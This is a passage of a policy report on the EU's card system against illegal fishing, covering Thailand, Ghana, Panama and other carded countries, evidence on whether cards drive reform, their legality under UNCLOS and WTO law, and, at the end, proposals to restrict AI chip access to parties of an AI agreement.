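Night fishing under the new Section 69 had not begun by early October 2026. In July more than 80 small-scale fishers took their objections to Deputy Prime Minister Yodchanan Wongsawat, who chairs the national fisheries policy committee. He halted work on a draft research plan for the nets.

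Officials then ran a preliminary test off Rayong on 3 and 4 October, using nets with a mesh of at least 0.6 centimetres. More than 25 people took part, including commercial and small-scale fishers, academics and members of conservation groups. They recorded the species and size of the catch and the share of young fish. After criticism on social media, the Department of Fisheries stressed in newswit's *กรมประมง…แจงชัด!! กรณี Pre-test อวนล้อมจับปลากะตัก* (2026) that it was collecting information and had not authorised this kind of fishing.

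Meanwhile, the government has been easing other rules. In June 2026 the transport minister told the Marine Department to speed up six changes that fishing companies wanted. Thairath's *Phiphat Accelerates Unlocking of 6 Fisheries Laws to Reduce Costs* (2026) lists them. Some are modest, such as clearer rules on vessel markings, and one raises the standard of crew training. The changes that matter more for control let owners build new vessels to fish outside territorial waters and let crew members with document problems work on temporary papers.

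New vessels could reverse part of the fall in fleet size, although their owners still need permits from the Department of Fisheries. Temporary papers can help a worker who has lost a document, but they make it harder for an inspector to be sure who is on board.

### The EU's response and the trade talks

The EU has not publicly threatened Thailand with a new card, although it gave Ghana and Panama second cards after their controls weakened. Thairath reported no criticism from the ambassador at the August 2026 meeting. The Thai minister thanked the EU for its support and described the lifting of the yellow card as a starting point for higher labour standards.

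The Commission may be raising the amendments in private, as it usually does before issuing a card. It may also be waiting to see how Thailand applies them. Allowing transshipment under strict supervision would be less of a problem than allowing it under rules that officials barely enforce.

Thailand still has reasons to care what the EU thinks. In 2024 it sold the EU 86,019 tonnes of seafood worth more than 14 billion baht, according to The Nation's *Fisheries Department issues hygiene standards for vessels exporting seafood to the EU* (2025). That was about 8 percent of its seafood exports by value. In October 2025, weeks after parliament loosened the fishing rules, new hygiene standards took effect for Thai vessels that supply the EU. The government was evidently still willing to adopt strict rules when sales directly depended on them.

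Thailand is also negotiating a free trade agreement with the EU and has made tuna a priority, after the United States raised tariffs on Thai goods. Europêche, which represents European fishing companies, wants the EU to leave tuna out of the agreement or impose strict rules on where the fish comes from. It claims that duty-free Thai tuna would threaten 25,000 European jobs and undercut fleets with higher standards. Its members would compete with Thai tuna, so they have a commercial reason to object, apart from illegal fishing.

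Thailand and the EU were still negotiating a free trade agreement in September 2026, when Thailand Business News' *Thailand Says No Final Agreement Reached in EU FTA Talks* (2026) reported that the Thai government denied accepting disputed rules on seeds. Until the talks end, the EU can offer lower tariffs, which Thailand wants, in return for commitments on transshipment, vessel tracking and labour. That would reward Thailand for agreeing, whereas the yellow card only threatened it with a loss.

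## Judging whether the cards caused lasting reform across countries

Thailand rewrote its fisheries law after a yellow card and later loosened some of the rules. To tell whether cards usually work, researchers need to know what changed in each country, whether the card caused it and whether it lasted.

The evidence that cards caused reform is strongest for new laws, which often followed a card within a year and dealt with faults the Commission had listed. It is mixed for enforcement. It is weak for treaty accessions, because many countries without a card joined the same treaty at about the same time. Hardly anyone has measured whether illegal fishing fell.

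Part of the difference arises because some results are easier to observe than others. Governments often publish figures on inspections and fines only for the period after the card, so there are no earlier figures to compare them with. More patrols also uncover more offences, so the recorded number can rise while the real number falls.

### Belize, Guinea and Solomon Islands

In a 2022 study, EJF, Oceana, The Nature Conservancy, The Pew Charitable Trusts and WWF compared Thailand with three smaller countries. They used public documents and interviews with fisheries officials, fishing companies, academics, campaigners and regional experts, but did not say how many people they interviewed. They looked for change in three indicators: legislation and regulation, compliance and enforcement, and the prevalence of IUU fishing.

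The study had no direct measure of how common IUU fishing was, so it counted the vessels flying each country's flag and those on the IUU lists of regional fisheries bodies. It also checked whether the US fisheries agency had named the country for IUU fishing.

| | Belize | Guinea | Solomon Islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Red, lifted December 2014 | Red, lifted October 2016 | Yellow, lifted February 2017 |
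| Main new law | 2013 | 2015 | 2015 |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to $3 million; no full record of fines imposed | More sea patrols; some large fines | More than twice as many fisheries officers; no data on fines |
| Vessels added to IUU lists after the card | None | None | None, but none were listed before |

The five groups campaign together for the card system, and they chose four countries whose cards the Commission had already lifted. The study can therefore show how a successful case unfolds, but not how often cards succeed. A study of Cambodia, Comoros and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines would have made the cards look much less effective.

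Belize provides the best evidence that a card caused a reform. When the government took back its ship register from a private company, the prime minister told local media that the government was even prepared to give the register up "in order to ensure the continued ability to export". Regional bodies had put 13 Belize-flagged vessels on their IUU lists before the card and have added none since.

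Belize's high-seas fishing fleet also shrank from 96 vessels in 2013 to 21 in 2020. But many of the vessels had changed flag, which suggests that Belize became less attractive to owners who fish illegally, not that they stopped doing so.

Belize also left three regional fisheries bodies in 2015 and 2016. EJF and its partners suggest Belize was concentrating its limited staff on the two bodies closest to home. At one of these, the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), Belize's record improved for a while. ICCAT noted several kinds of breach in most years from 2012 to 2015, none in 2016 and 2017, and some again in 2018 and 2019.

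Guinea changed its laws but had trouble applying them. It issued four decrees, on aerial patrols, satellite tracking, landings and penalties, and then revised its fisheries law. Its patrols spent 123 days at sea in 2018 and 180 in 2019, still short of the 220 days a year recommended to deter illegal fishing. In 2018 it fined one Chinese-owned vessel EUR 500,000 for fishing without a licence.

Guinea's record at ICCAT hardly changed. Every year from 2009 to 2019, ICCAT noted failures to comply with reporting requirements, conservation rules and catch limits, so the problems began before the card and continued after the ban ended. Yet in 2018 Guinea received the top score on the same self-reported UN indicator as Thailand.

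In Solomon Islands, some of the changes started too early for the card to have caused them. The yellow card came in December 2014, but the country's tuna management plan and its national plan against IUU fishing both date from that year, and all its purse seiners already carried observers by 2013. Fewer than 10 percent of its longliners carry observers even now, according to the study.

The card had a clearer effect on staffing. Government and industry interviewees largely credited it with getting the fisheries ministry to more than double its officers in 2016. The Commission had complained about weak laws and poor records but had no evidence of past IUU fishing by Solomon Islands vessels, so the study couldn't show a fall in illegal fishing.

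All four countries began changing their laws within a year of receiving a card, and EJF and its partners judged the system most effective at prompting such changes. They acknowledge that a new law doesn't guarantee enforcement.

### Evidence from outside the campaign

*Research and Evaluation of Import Control Rules* (Gillhespy, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studied Ghana, Indonesia and Peru for the consultancy Itad. The researchers asked local experts to name the most important changes in fishing over the past ten years, then looked for what had contributed to each one. Starting from the changes makes it harder to credit the EU with everything that happened after a card, but the method still depends on what people remember and are willing to say.

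The team interviewed 53 people in the three countries, and four more about other countries. It had also planned to study Belize but could not get the government's permission. Most interviewees said IUU fishing was still a problem but had decreased over ten years. The researchers did not ask interviewees about their own part in it, since few would have answered honestly.

This work is only partly independent of the campaign. The Walton Family Foundation, which commissioned it, also supports coalitions against IUU fishing. The team took much of its evidence on Belize, Guinea and Thailand from the 2022 study, and at least once made the result look better than it was. It credits Belize with cutting its high-seas fleet from 443 vessels to 44, but 443 was the highest count from 1999 to 2005, long before the card.

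Peru has never received a card. It registered most of its fishing vessels and required tracking equipment, partly to satisfy the EU, the United States and Japan, which buy its seafood. Foreign vessels kept getting around the tracking rules until October 2024, when nationwide protests by Peruvian fishers pushed the government to quickly close the loopholes.

Some Peruvian interviewees thought that catch documents had made corruption worse, because more paperwork gave officials more chances to demand bribes.

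Surdej (2025), in *Creating External Impacts*, examined Vietnam using published sources and without funding from a campaign group. Vietnam responded to its yellow card with a new fisheries law, two decrees and ten further legal documents. But by 2023, Commission inspectors found that Vietnam had fully carried out only two of their nine recommendations, on tracing fish and working with other countries. Surdej concluded that EU pressure was strong enough to change the law but not to ensure that officials applied it.

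According to official figures, violations by Vietnamese fishers in foreign waters fell from 2,419 in 2017 to 447 in 2021. Outside observers suspect undercounting, because some crews switch off their tracking equipment or move it to another boat. Provincial officials also have reasons to be lenient, since fishing supports many coastal families and the government celebrates fishers as defenders of Vietnam's claims at sea.

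### Which countries get released

The Ewha study of 26 carded countries, *Effects of the EU's Carding System for IUU Fishing*, also looked for traits that predict whether the Commission lifts a country's card. It used logit and probit models, which estimate how each trait changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Countries with more corruption and larger catches of wild fish were less likely to have their cards lifted.

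Both results are plausible, because a large catch usually means more vessels and landing places to control, and corrupt inspectors can make a good law useless. In Ghana, Gillhespy and colleagues heard that many inspectors took fish for themselves from the vessels they inspected.

But 26 countries are a small sample, and there are clear exceptions. Thailand and South Korea have large fisheries and got their cards lifted, while Saint Kitts and Nevis has a tiny one and has been under a yellow card since 2014. The models also predict the Commission's decision rather than whether fishing practices improved. If the Commission is stricter with countries it regards as corrupt, corruption will predict a longer wait even where controls have improved.

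### Joining the Port State Measures Agreement

Treaty accessions are easier to compare, because the dates are public for countries with and without a card. The table shows when 18 carded countries joined the Port State Measures Agreement, the treaty on closing ports to IUU vessels. The dates come from ECOLEX's *Agreement on Port State Measures* (2009), an environmental law database entry that runs to August 2020. FAO's *Parties to the PSMA* shows which countries have joined since.

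| Country | Under a yellow or red card | Joined the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | November 2012 – June 2016 | January 2011, before the card |
| Senegal | Since May 2024 | March 2017, before the card |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | Since December 2014 | December 2015, under the card |
| Thailand | April 2015 – January 2019 | May 2016, under the card |
| Guinea | November 2012 – October 2016 | June 2016, under the card |
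| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | Since December 2014 | June 2016, under the card |
| Vietnam | Since October 2017 | January 2019, under the card |
| Trinidad and Tobago | Since April 2016 | October 2019, under the card |
| Cambodia | Since November 2012 | December 2019, under the card |
| Comoros | Since October 2015 | After August 2020, under the card |
| South Korea | November 2013 – April 2015 | January 2016, after release |
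| Philippines | June 2014 – April 2015 | April 2018, after release |
| Panama | Until 2014; again since December 2019 | November 2016, between two cards |
| Ghana | November 2013 – October 2015; again since June 2021 | November 2016, between two cards |
| Belize | November 2012 – December 2014 | Not a member |
| Solomon Islands | December 2014 – February 2017 | Not a member |
| Kiribati | April 2016 – December 2020 | Not a member |
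| Cameroon | Since February 2021 | Not a member |

Eight of the 18 joined while under a card and may have been responding to pressure, but many governments were joining anyway around June 2016, when the treaty came into force. Of the 22 non-EU countries that joined in 2016, 14 have never received a card. Thailand joined on 6 May 2016, the same day as Dominica and Tonga, which have never had one.

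Of the 28 countries that have received a card, 22 are now members. Excluding Taiwan and Curaçao, which are not in the UN, the share is 22 of 26, or about 85 percent. Among the roughly 100 other coastal states outside the EU, about 60 have joined, or about 60 percent.

The cards might explain some of that gap. However, the EU mostly gives cards to countries with sizeable fleets, busy fishing ports or open ship registers, and these countries have more reason to join a treaty on port inspections. Some had also been interested in joining for years. Ghana signed the treaty in 2010, three years before its first card, but did not ratify it until 2016.

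Countries evidently don't have to join to have a card lifted. The Commission lifted the cards of Belize, Solomon Islands and Kiribati, which have not joined, and those of South Korea and the Philippines before they joined. Joining is also not enough to end a ban, since four of the five countries now under a red card are members.

China joined in 2025 (FAO 2025), after more than a decade of talks with the EU but without receiving a card. Those talks may have helped, but China also had its own reasons to care about its reputation as a fishing nation.

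### Satellite evidence on fishing itself

The best measurements of a change in fishing at sea come from Indonesia, which the EU never carded. The Commission held private talks with Indonesia's government from 2011 to 2016. In 2014 a new fisheries minister, Susi Pudjiastuti, banned foreign fishing vessels from Indonesian waters and stopped vessels from transferring fish at sea. The authorities sank up to 500 vessels caught fishing illegally.

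Global Fishing Watch, a group that tracks vessels by satellite, found that foreign vessels then spent about 90 percent fewer hours fishing in Indonesian waters. Cabral and colleagues estimated in 2018 that total fishing pressure fell by 25 to 35 percent, even after accounting for growth in the domestic fleet. Gillhespy and colleagues cite both results.

These figures measure fishing much more directly than a count of new laws does, but they don't isolate illegal fishing, because the ban also removed foreign vessels that had been fishing legally. Tracking can miss vessels whose crews switch off their equipment, and vessels that left Indonesia may have gone to fish illegally elsewhere.

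It is also uncertain how much the EU contributed to the ban. Indonesian officials told the Itad team that the EU had influenced them behind the scenes. Indonesia had seen its neighbours receive cards and wanted a trade agreement that a card of its own could endanger. But the government also resented Chinese vessels fishing in its waters, and overfishing was already a domestic problem.

Neither the Itad team nor the campaign groups present similar before-and-after tracking data for a country that received a card. Their figures on fleet size are a poor substitute. In Ghana, for example, the number of industrial trawlers, which had done much of the illegal fishing there, fell from 76 to 40. That probably helped Ghana's waters, but the vessels that left may still be fishing illegally elsewhere.

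### Why before-and-after comparisons can mislead

Carded countries usually face other pressures too. Thailand, for example, was also trying to address concerns about forced labour from the United States and seafood buyers. Regional fisheries bodies also demand better controls, and private labels such as the Marine Stewardship Council's reward them. In Indonesia, these labels did more than foreign import rules to bring small boats under regulation, according to Gillhespy and colleagues.

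These pressures can also strengthen each other. A card gives reformers inside a government an argument against colleagues who would rather do nothing, and public anger about foreign trawlers makes that argument easier to win. The card may then be necessary for the reform but not sufficient, so assigning it a percentage of the credit would mean little.

Researchers who count every lifted card as a success are also relying on the Commission's judgment of its own policy. The Commission has an interest in showing results, and sometimes in better relations with a trading partner, so it could lift a card too early. It could also keep a card in place too long, because a relapse soon after lifting it would be embarrassing.

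The Commission publicly explains why it lifts a card, but it doesn't publish its inspection reports, so outsiders can't compare the explanation with what its inspectors found. Surdej argues that a proper evaluation would need more open access to the Commission's dealings with carded countries. It also takes years to see whether officials apply a new law and keep applying it, even though a country can pass one quickly.

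### The countries that never got a card

The Commission starts with private talks, so researchers who study only carded countries miss many of those that gave in early. They can use the early figures to estimate roughly how much this matters.

According to IUU Watch, the EU had approached almost 50 countries by February 2016. It had given 20 of them a yellow card and lifted nine of those cards after reforms. Most of the countries it approached had made the main changes without any public warning.

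If "most" means 26, the smallest majority of 50, then adding the nine countries that reformed after a card gives 35 of 50, or 70 percent. A researcher who looked only at the 20 carded countries would find a success rate of 45 percent.

That calculation assumes the 26 countries reformed because they feared a card. Some may have already planned the changes, or wanted the technical help that came with the talks. Nobody has published a list of these countries and their reforms. The Commission may also have spared some countries a card for reasons other than good conduct, as its critics suspect it did with China.

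Private talks also make carded countries harder to study. Thai officials expected a card and were already drafting a new law months before it came. A researcher who measures change from the day of the yellow card would count such early reforms as part of the "before" period and underestimate the card's effect.

### A comparison that would settle more

A better test would compare carded countries with similar countries that the Commission had not yet approached. The estimate would be:

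Effect of the threat = change in countries under threat − change in similar countries not under threat

If suspicious fishing falls from 1,000 hours a month to 600 in the countries under threat and from 1,000 to 800 in the comparison countries, the threat accounts for 200 hours of the 400-hour drop, because the comparison countries improved by 200 hours without it. If the comparison countries were in private talks with the EU, some of their improvement would also be due to the threat, and the estimate would be too low.

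"Suspicious fishing" needs a definition that doesn't depend on how hard a government looks for offences. Satellite radar can detect large vessels even when their tracking equipment is off, and researchers could match these detections with lists of licensed vessels, closed seasons and coastal zones reserved for small boats. They would also need to follow individual vessels that change flag, to see whether illegal fishing had only moved. They should keep measuring for at least five years after the Commission lifts a card, since Panama and Ghana each received a second yellow card about five years after the first was lifted.

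The comparison would still miss some offences. Radar doesn't show whether a captain recorded the wrong species or used too fine a mesh, and it misses many small wooden boats. With only 28 carded countries, many of them tiny, the result would also have a wide margin of error.

Choosing comparison countries is harder than measuring reform. The Commission approaches countries because it suspects weak controls, so those it leaves alone probably differ from the start. The Commission could help by publishing when each round of private talks began and what it had found by then. If ten countries look equally bad and there are only enough inspectors for five, it could also randomly choose which five to approach first. The others would be a fair comparison until their turn came.

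### Panama and Ghana receive a second card

The Commission withdrew Panama's first yellow card in 2014 and issued a second in December 2019, after the country's controls weakened. NUS Centre for International Law's *Panama’s Second Yellow Card* treats the decision as an expansion of the EU's trade measures through the application of existing law. Panama had joined the Port State Measures Agreement in 2016, so membership did not prevent the relapse. There is no record that the Commission has lifted the second card, which is now seven years old.

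More is known about what went wrong in Ghana. After receiving its first card in November 2013, the country strengthened its law, raised penalties, set up a fisheries enforcement unit, adopted a management plan and improved the tracing of its exports. The Commission lifted the card in October 2015, and IUU Watch presented Ghana as a success in 2016.

In 2015, Ghana also banned the transfer of fish between vessels at sea, known locally as "saiko", but the practice continued. The Commission issued a second yellow card in June 2021, mainly because of illegal transfers at sea, poor monitoring of vessels and penalties that did not deter offenders.

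Gillhespy and colleagues conclude that political will faded after the first card, and that Ghana might have avoided the second card by keeping its promises. Enforcement was also expensive for an industry under strain. Profits in small-scale fishing reportedly fell by about 40 percent between 2012 and 2016, and a 30-day trawler trip cost about 120,000 US dollars. Trawler owners who can't cover such costs with legal catches have a strong reason to break the rules.

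The second card prompted more reforms. Ghana adopted a new national plan against IUU fishing for 2021 to 2025, improved its vessel tracking and began testing electronic monitoring on trawlers. It also limited trawlers to 30 days at sea, which makes it harder for them to stay out and transfer their catch. Interviewees told the Itad team that illegal transfers had decreased, and many trawlers left the country.

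The EU may have less leverage over Ghana than it once did. China became the largest buyer of Ghana's fish in 2023, although the EU remained the main market for its tuna.

Ghana's second yellow card has already lasted more than twice as long as its first. In July 2026, Business & Financial Times' *Fisheries sector fears protracted validity of EU yellow card* (2026) reported growing uncertainty in the industry after five years under the card. By September, the government was asking the EU to lift it, according to *Ghana seeks EU clearance of yellow card over illegal fishing* (2026).

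Ghanaian Times' *EJF congratulates Fisheries Minister on progress in fisheries governance* (2026) reports that EJF's founder, Steve Trent, wrote to Ghana's fisheries minister, Emelia Arthur, on 1 December 2026 to congratulate her on significant progress in fisheries governance and transparency. EJF has long criticised illegal trawling in Ghana, so its praise carries some weight. But Ghana also received praise in 2015 for its new laws and plans, and six years later it was under warning again.

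## Whether one market may impose rules on states that never accepted them

Ghana wants the EU to lift its card, but neither Ghana nor any other exporting country agreed to the system the Commission uses to judge them. Critics see this as one large market imposing its rules on weaker countries. Defenders reply that the EU is holding countries to duties they already had.

Most carded states had broken treaties or regional rules they had accepted, and the EU's legal position is strong in those cases. Its position is weaker when it holds a country to the rules of a regional fisheries body that the country never joined.

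### The case against the cards

The Commission both accuses a country and decides the case, and it doesn't publish the recommendations it sends to carded countries. According to Naiki and Rakpong, the legal scholar Eva van der Marel objects that outsiders can't tell whether the Commission treats countries equally. A carded government may prefer this secrecy because it hides the details of its failings, but the exporters and fishers who would lose income under a ban have no say in the matter.

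Critics also question where the rules come from. The decision on Thailand relied partly on the FAO's 2001 plan of action, which is voluntary. The same plan discourages what the EU is doing. Churchill (2019) points out in *International Trade Law Aspects of Measures to combat IUU and Unsustainable Fishing* that the plan reserves trade measures for exceptional circumstances and says unilateral ones "should be avoided".

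The burden of a red card also falls on crews that obeyed the rules, who lose the EU market along with those that didn't, and on developing countries, which have to find money for patrols, tracking equipment and inspectors.

The effect on small-scale fishers is less clear. In Thailand they may have gained, because the new law kept commercial vessels away from the coast. Naiki and Rakpong mention that the EU's pressure could harm small-scale fishers, but they did not study whether it did.

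### The case for the cards

Countries that register fishing vessels, called flag states, had duties long before the EU wrote its regulation. Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires them to exercise effective control over their ships. Articles 117 and 118 require countries to cooperate in conserving fish on the high seas.

In 2015 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a flag state must do its utmost to prevent illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing by its vessels. A country doesn't breach this duty just because one captain fishes illegally. The Commission applies a similar standard when it asks whether a country has adequate laws, inspections and penalties. The legal scholar Cooreman therefore argues that the EU enforces existing obligations rather than creating new ones.

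The EU is also deciding what may enter its own market. Joanne Scott, a scholar of EU law whom Naiki and Rakpong discuss, argues that a buyer who could prevent environmental wrongdoing abroad and does nothing may be complicit in it. Scott adds the condition that the EU must weigh the harm its measures do in the exporting country.

Bans usually come after long talks. When the Commission gave Sri Lanka a red card in 2014, it said this followed "four years of intense dialogue". Pew Charitable Trusts inferred in *EU's Global Action Drives Countries to Fight Illegal Fishing* (2014) that the talks had started about two years before the yellow card.

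Defenders can also show that the EU sought wider agreement. From 2006 to 2014 it submitted proposals and papers to the Antarctic fisheries body on trade measures against countries involved in IUU fishing, but several members blocked the necessary consensus. Fish stocks can also collapse long before governments agree. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), governments negotiated over fishing subsidies for 21 years and produced only a partial agreement, according to *An Environmental Agreement in a Trade Court*.

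Slow negotiations are a good reason to act without every country's consent, but not to act without independent review, because the EU could keep the cards and still let an outside panel hear appeals.

### Fishing by countries that never joined

Suppose a regional fisheries body limits the catch of toothfish in Antarctic waters. A vessel from a member country is fishing illegally if it ignores the limit. A vessel from a non-member country that fishes beyond the limit does the same damage, but its flag state never accepted the limit, and under a basic rule of international law, a treaty binds only the countries that join it.

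*Combating Unregulated Fishing Through Unilateral Trade Measures* (Urrutia, 2018) describes how owners exploit this. The Asian Warrior, a vessel that fished in the Antarctic, changed its name 17 times between 2003 and 2018 and flew the flags of at least nine countries.

The UN Fish Stocks Agreement requires its parties to join the relevant regional fisheries body, apply that body's rules without joining, or keep their vessels out of its area. But the agreement had only 89 parties in 2018, and it doesn't bind anyone else.

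In 2012 the EU gave yellow cards to two countries outside both the agreement and the regional bodies concerned:

- Togo had at least 11 vessels on the blacklists of regional bodies, including those for Atlantic tuna and the Antarctic. It had joined none of these bodies, although it was a party to UNCLOS.
- Cambodia had two vessels that fished in Antarctic waters in 2010 against the regional rules. It had not even joined UNCLOS.

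The Commission argued that the blacklisted vessels showed Cambodia had failed to carry out its duties as a flag state. It said that whether Cambodia had ratified UNCLOS was "immaterial", because the relevant articles were customary international law. A practice becomes customary law, which binds states even without a treaty, when states generally follow it and regard it as a legal duty.

Many lawyers accept that Article 94 reflects customary law. The Commission's argument is weak where it then reads into the article a duty to obey the rules of regional bodies. The legal scholar Mercedes Rosello called this overreach, because Article 94 contains no such duty. The Fish Stocks Agreement was the first general treaty to include it, and neither country had joined that agreement.

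The United States does much the same with less legal argument. Its law defines IUU fishing to include fishing by non-parties that undermines an agreement the United States has joined. In 2009 its fisheries agency named Panama over two vessels in the north-west Atlantic, and in 2013 it named Tanzania over four in the Antarctic. Neither country belonged to the regional body concerned. A named country that doesn't act can face an import ban.

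The cards come closest to forcing countries into an agreement when the EU treats non-members' fishing as illegal, because a country then loses most of the benefit of staying outside. Togo could still have avoided the problem by following the regional rules without joining, or by keeping its vessels out of those waters.

Urrutia argues that the EU and US measures may help to create a new customary rule against illegal fishing, but doesn't claim that the rule already exists. The two may have extra influence in forming one because they are large markets with major fishing interests. Urrutia also notes that the countries they targeted seem to have accepted the measures or kept quiet.

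That silence is weak evidence of consent, because a small country may think the EU is wrong about the law and still decide that arguing isn't worth the trouble. The results are also mixed, since the Commission lifted Togo's yellow card in 2014 but Cambodia is still under a ban.

Another scholar, Andrew Serdy, thinks the case that the duty has become customary law is now fairly strong, but he warns that if existing members have already divided up the catch, a country that joins late may have to obey the limits and get hardly any fish. A rule that binds outsiders is easier to defend if they can join on fair terms.

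States that wanted to pressure others to join an AI agreement would have a weaker legal position than the EU has on fishing, because no general treaty or long-standing custom gives states duties over AI comparable to those a flag state has over its fishing vessels.

### The trade-law test

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) contains the WTO's main rules on trade in goods. Article XI forbids most bans on imports and exports, so an EU ban on a country's fish probably breaks it unless an exception applies. Article XX(g) makes an exception for measures related to conserving exhaustible natural resources, but the opening paragraph of Article XX still forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade.

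The main precedent is the shrimp-turtle case. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require their fleets to protect sea turtles as American rules did. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that turtles were an exhaustible resource but found that the United States had applied its ban unfairly. The United States then made its rules more flexible and tried seriously to negotiate, and the Appellate Body upheld the rules in 2001.

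| Condition | Fault in the original US ban | EU cards |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Required essentially the same programme everywhere | Consider a developing country's capacity |
| Negotiation | Serious talks with some exporters but not others | Dialogue with about 90 countries |
| Fair procedure | No formal hearing, written reasons or appeal | Written reasons and a chance to reply, but no independent appeal in the regulation |

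Auld (2017), in *Trade Measures to Prevent Illegal Fishing and the WTO*, thinks the EU's rules are well crafted but could still fail the WTO's test on discrimination. The trade lawyer Margaret Young calls the IUU Regulation a model of compliance with WTO law. Both mainly assess the rules' design, but a complaint could also challenge how the Commission applies them. A country with a card might point out, for example, that China has none.

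A complainant could also argue that the EU should clean up its own fishing first, as a less discriminatory way to protect fish stocks. Auld answers that the EU has to act at home and abroad, since neither is enough alone. The charge of disguised protectionism, which a former Thai member of parliament made after Thailand's yellow card, is weaker because the EU needs imports to meet its demand for fish.

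States probably can't avoid the trade-law test by signing a treaty that permits bans among themselves. Auld considers whether the Port State Measures Agreement could change GATT rules between its members in this way. A 2015 Appellate Body ruling on Peruvian farm duties suggests that it can't, because the WTO has its own procedures for amendments and waivers. Even if it could, the treaty would not remove the trade rights of a country that hadn't signed it.

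There is no record of a carded state challenging its card at the WTO. This doesn't show that the cards are lawful. A yellow card doesn't ban any imports, so there is little to challenge. Most countries with a red card sell the EU too little fish to justify years of litigation. A government that wants its card lifted also has a reason not to sue the Commission.

The EU itself has complained about similar measures. In 2000 it started a WTO case against Chile over restrictions that affected the transit and import of swordfish. The two sides settled before a panel ruled.

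### The Faroe Islands' complaint over herring

The WTO came closest to ruling on EU measures of this kind in a dispute with the Faroe Islands, a self-governing part of Denmark that is outside the EU. The Faroes shared a herring stock with the EU, Iceland, Norway and Russia. They walked out of the talks on dividing the 2013 catch and raised their own quota by 145 percent, according to a question in the European Parliament (2014).

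In August 2013 the EU banned imports of herring and mackerel caught under Faroese control and closed its ports to vessels that caught or carried the fish. The Faroes stood to lose a lot, because fish made up 95 percent of their goods exports in 2014 and nearly half of all their exports went to the EU.

The ban did not rest on the IUU Regulation. The EU used Regulation 1026/2012, which targets countries that allow unsustainable fishing of a shared stock. The two kinds of ban differ in scope:

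| | Red card | Herring measures |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Nearly all wild marine fish | Herring and mackerel |
| Vessels | Those flying the country's flag | Also foreign vessels licensed to fish in Faroese waters |
| Dispute | Weak control of fishing | Size and division of the catch |

Denmark took the case to the WTO in November 2013 on behalf of the Faroes. This was the first WTO complaint by an EU member state, according to *The Faroe Islands’ Response to EU Trade Restrictions on Atlanto-Scandian Herring*, a commentary published by UiT, the Arctic University of Norway. Denmark also began arbitration under UNCLOS, which requires countries to seek agreement on shared stocks.

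The WTO agreed to set up a panel in February 2014, according to Undercurrent News' *WTO establishes panel in Faroes, EU dispute* (2014). In June the EU and the Faroes reached a political understanding. The EU repealed its measures from 20 August, and both cases ended without a ruling.

After the ban, the Faroes accepted a quota of 40,000 tonnes. This was far less than the 105,230 tonnes they had claimed, but 9,000 more than the 31,000 the others had originally allocated them. The legal cases may have helped them bargain, although the settlement doesn't show how much.

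The EU had more obvious self-interest than in most card cases, because it was competing with the Faroes for the same fish. The Faroese prime minister accused it of imposing a division that "it alone considers to be equitable". Auld rejects the accusation because the other countries had also agreed to the division. Even if a panel had ruled against the EU, that would not have settled whether the cards were lawful.

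### Legitimacy in the Thai case

Even a lawful policy can be unfair. Naiki and Rakpong judged the EU's pressure on Thailand by two standards. "Input legitimacy" concerns how the EU made its decisions, including whether it gave reasons and let affected people take part. "Output legitimacy" concerns whether the results solved the problem.

They conclude that the EU did well on results, because its advice and monitoring helped Thailand reform. But they think it did worse on process, because it published so little about the talks that outsiders can't judge how good its advice was.

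The clearest problem was the EU's request for better working conditions, which the IUU Regulation doesn't cover. Naiki and Rakpong conclude that adding this request was not procedurally legitimate, even though it encouraged reforms that workers needed. Rushing the reforms also did some harm, because the new fishing labour law overlapped with the general labour law.

Thailand's military government accepted the EU's case, but this is only limited evidence of consent, because Thai fishers and workers had little say in Brussels or Bangkok. Naiki and Rakpong also warn against generalising from Thailand to other countries that received cards.

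### EU-owned vessels under foreign flags

The EU's own record makes its demands harder to defend. It has subsidised its fleets for years, and by one 2012 estimate, subsidies supported a third of the Spanish fleets' catch. EU ministers have also set some quotas above scientific advice. In the EU's defence, Auld notes that it has ended boat-building subsidies and that the Commission has repeatedly taken Spain and France to court over fishing rules. The Commission lifts a card when a country makes real progress, even if it hasn't eliminated IUU fishing, so it is reasonable to judge the EU by its progress too.

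Vessels that Europeans own under foreign flags are a more serious problem. Oceana's *NGOs urge the European Commission to end the use of ‘flags of convenience’ in fisheries* identifies 105 high-risk vessels, which fly the flags of 20 countries and have presumed owners in 16 member states. Oceana counts a flag as risky if the country has a yellow card, is on the EU's list of tax havens, or is classed as a flag of convenience by the International Transport Workers' Federation, so a vessel can be labelled high-risk for reasons unrelated to fishing.

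Spain has the largest share. SeafoodSource's *Oceana study finds Spanish companies among top offenders of hiding vessel ownership* reports that Spanish companies own at least 228 fishing vessels under non-EU flags, more than the 199 in Spain's official distant-water fleet. At least 40 of these foreign-flagged vessels are registered in countries that have received a yellow card, such as Ecuador, Panama and Senegal.

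EU citizens can usually own fishing vessels under a foreign flag legally, because EU law forbids this only when the flag country is listed. European companies can therefore profit from the same weak controls that the Commission criticises in the flag state. Panama might reasonably object that it gets a public warning while the vessels' owners in Spain do not.

The flag state still has to control its vessels, whoever owns them, so the EU's laxity with European owners is a better argument for stricter rules on them than for dropping the cards. The Commission has begun to respond, promising in June 2025 to tackle flags of convenience and make vessel ownership fully transparent, and proposing stronger rules on open registers in 2026 (Changeur, *European Commission proposes strengthening rules on open registers and flags of convenience*).

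Member states don't require their citizens and companies to report an interest in a foreign-flagged vessel, according to Oceana's *EU-owned vessels using flags of convenience and tax havens can undermine fight against illegal fishing*. Without such reports, national authorities may not know that a European owns a vessel under a banned flag, in which case they can't enforce the ownership ban.

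## Proposals and practice in withholding chips and cloud access

No AI agreement in force denies chips to countries that stay outside it. The most detailed plan for such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every mental task. Under MIRI's plan, only countries that joined could buy AI chips.

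The United States already decides who may buy most of the world's best AI chips. It has used this power to change what foreign companies and governments do, usually to keep computing power away from China. There is no record that it has offered chips in return for joining an AI treaty.

### What MIRI's draft would deny to non-parties

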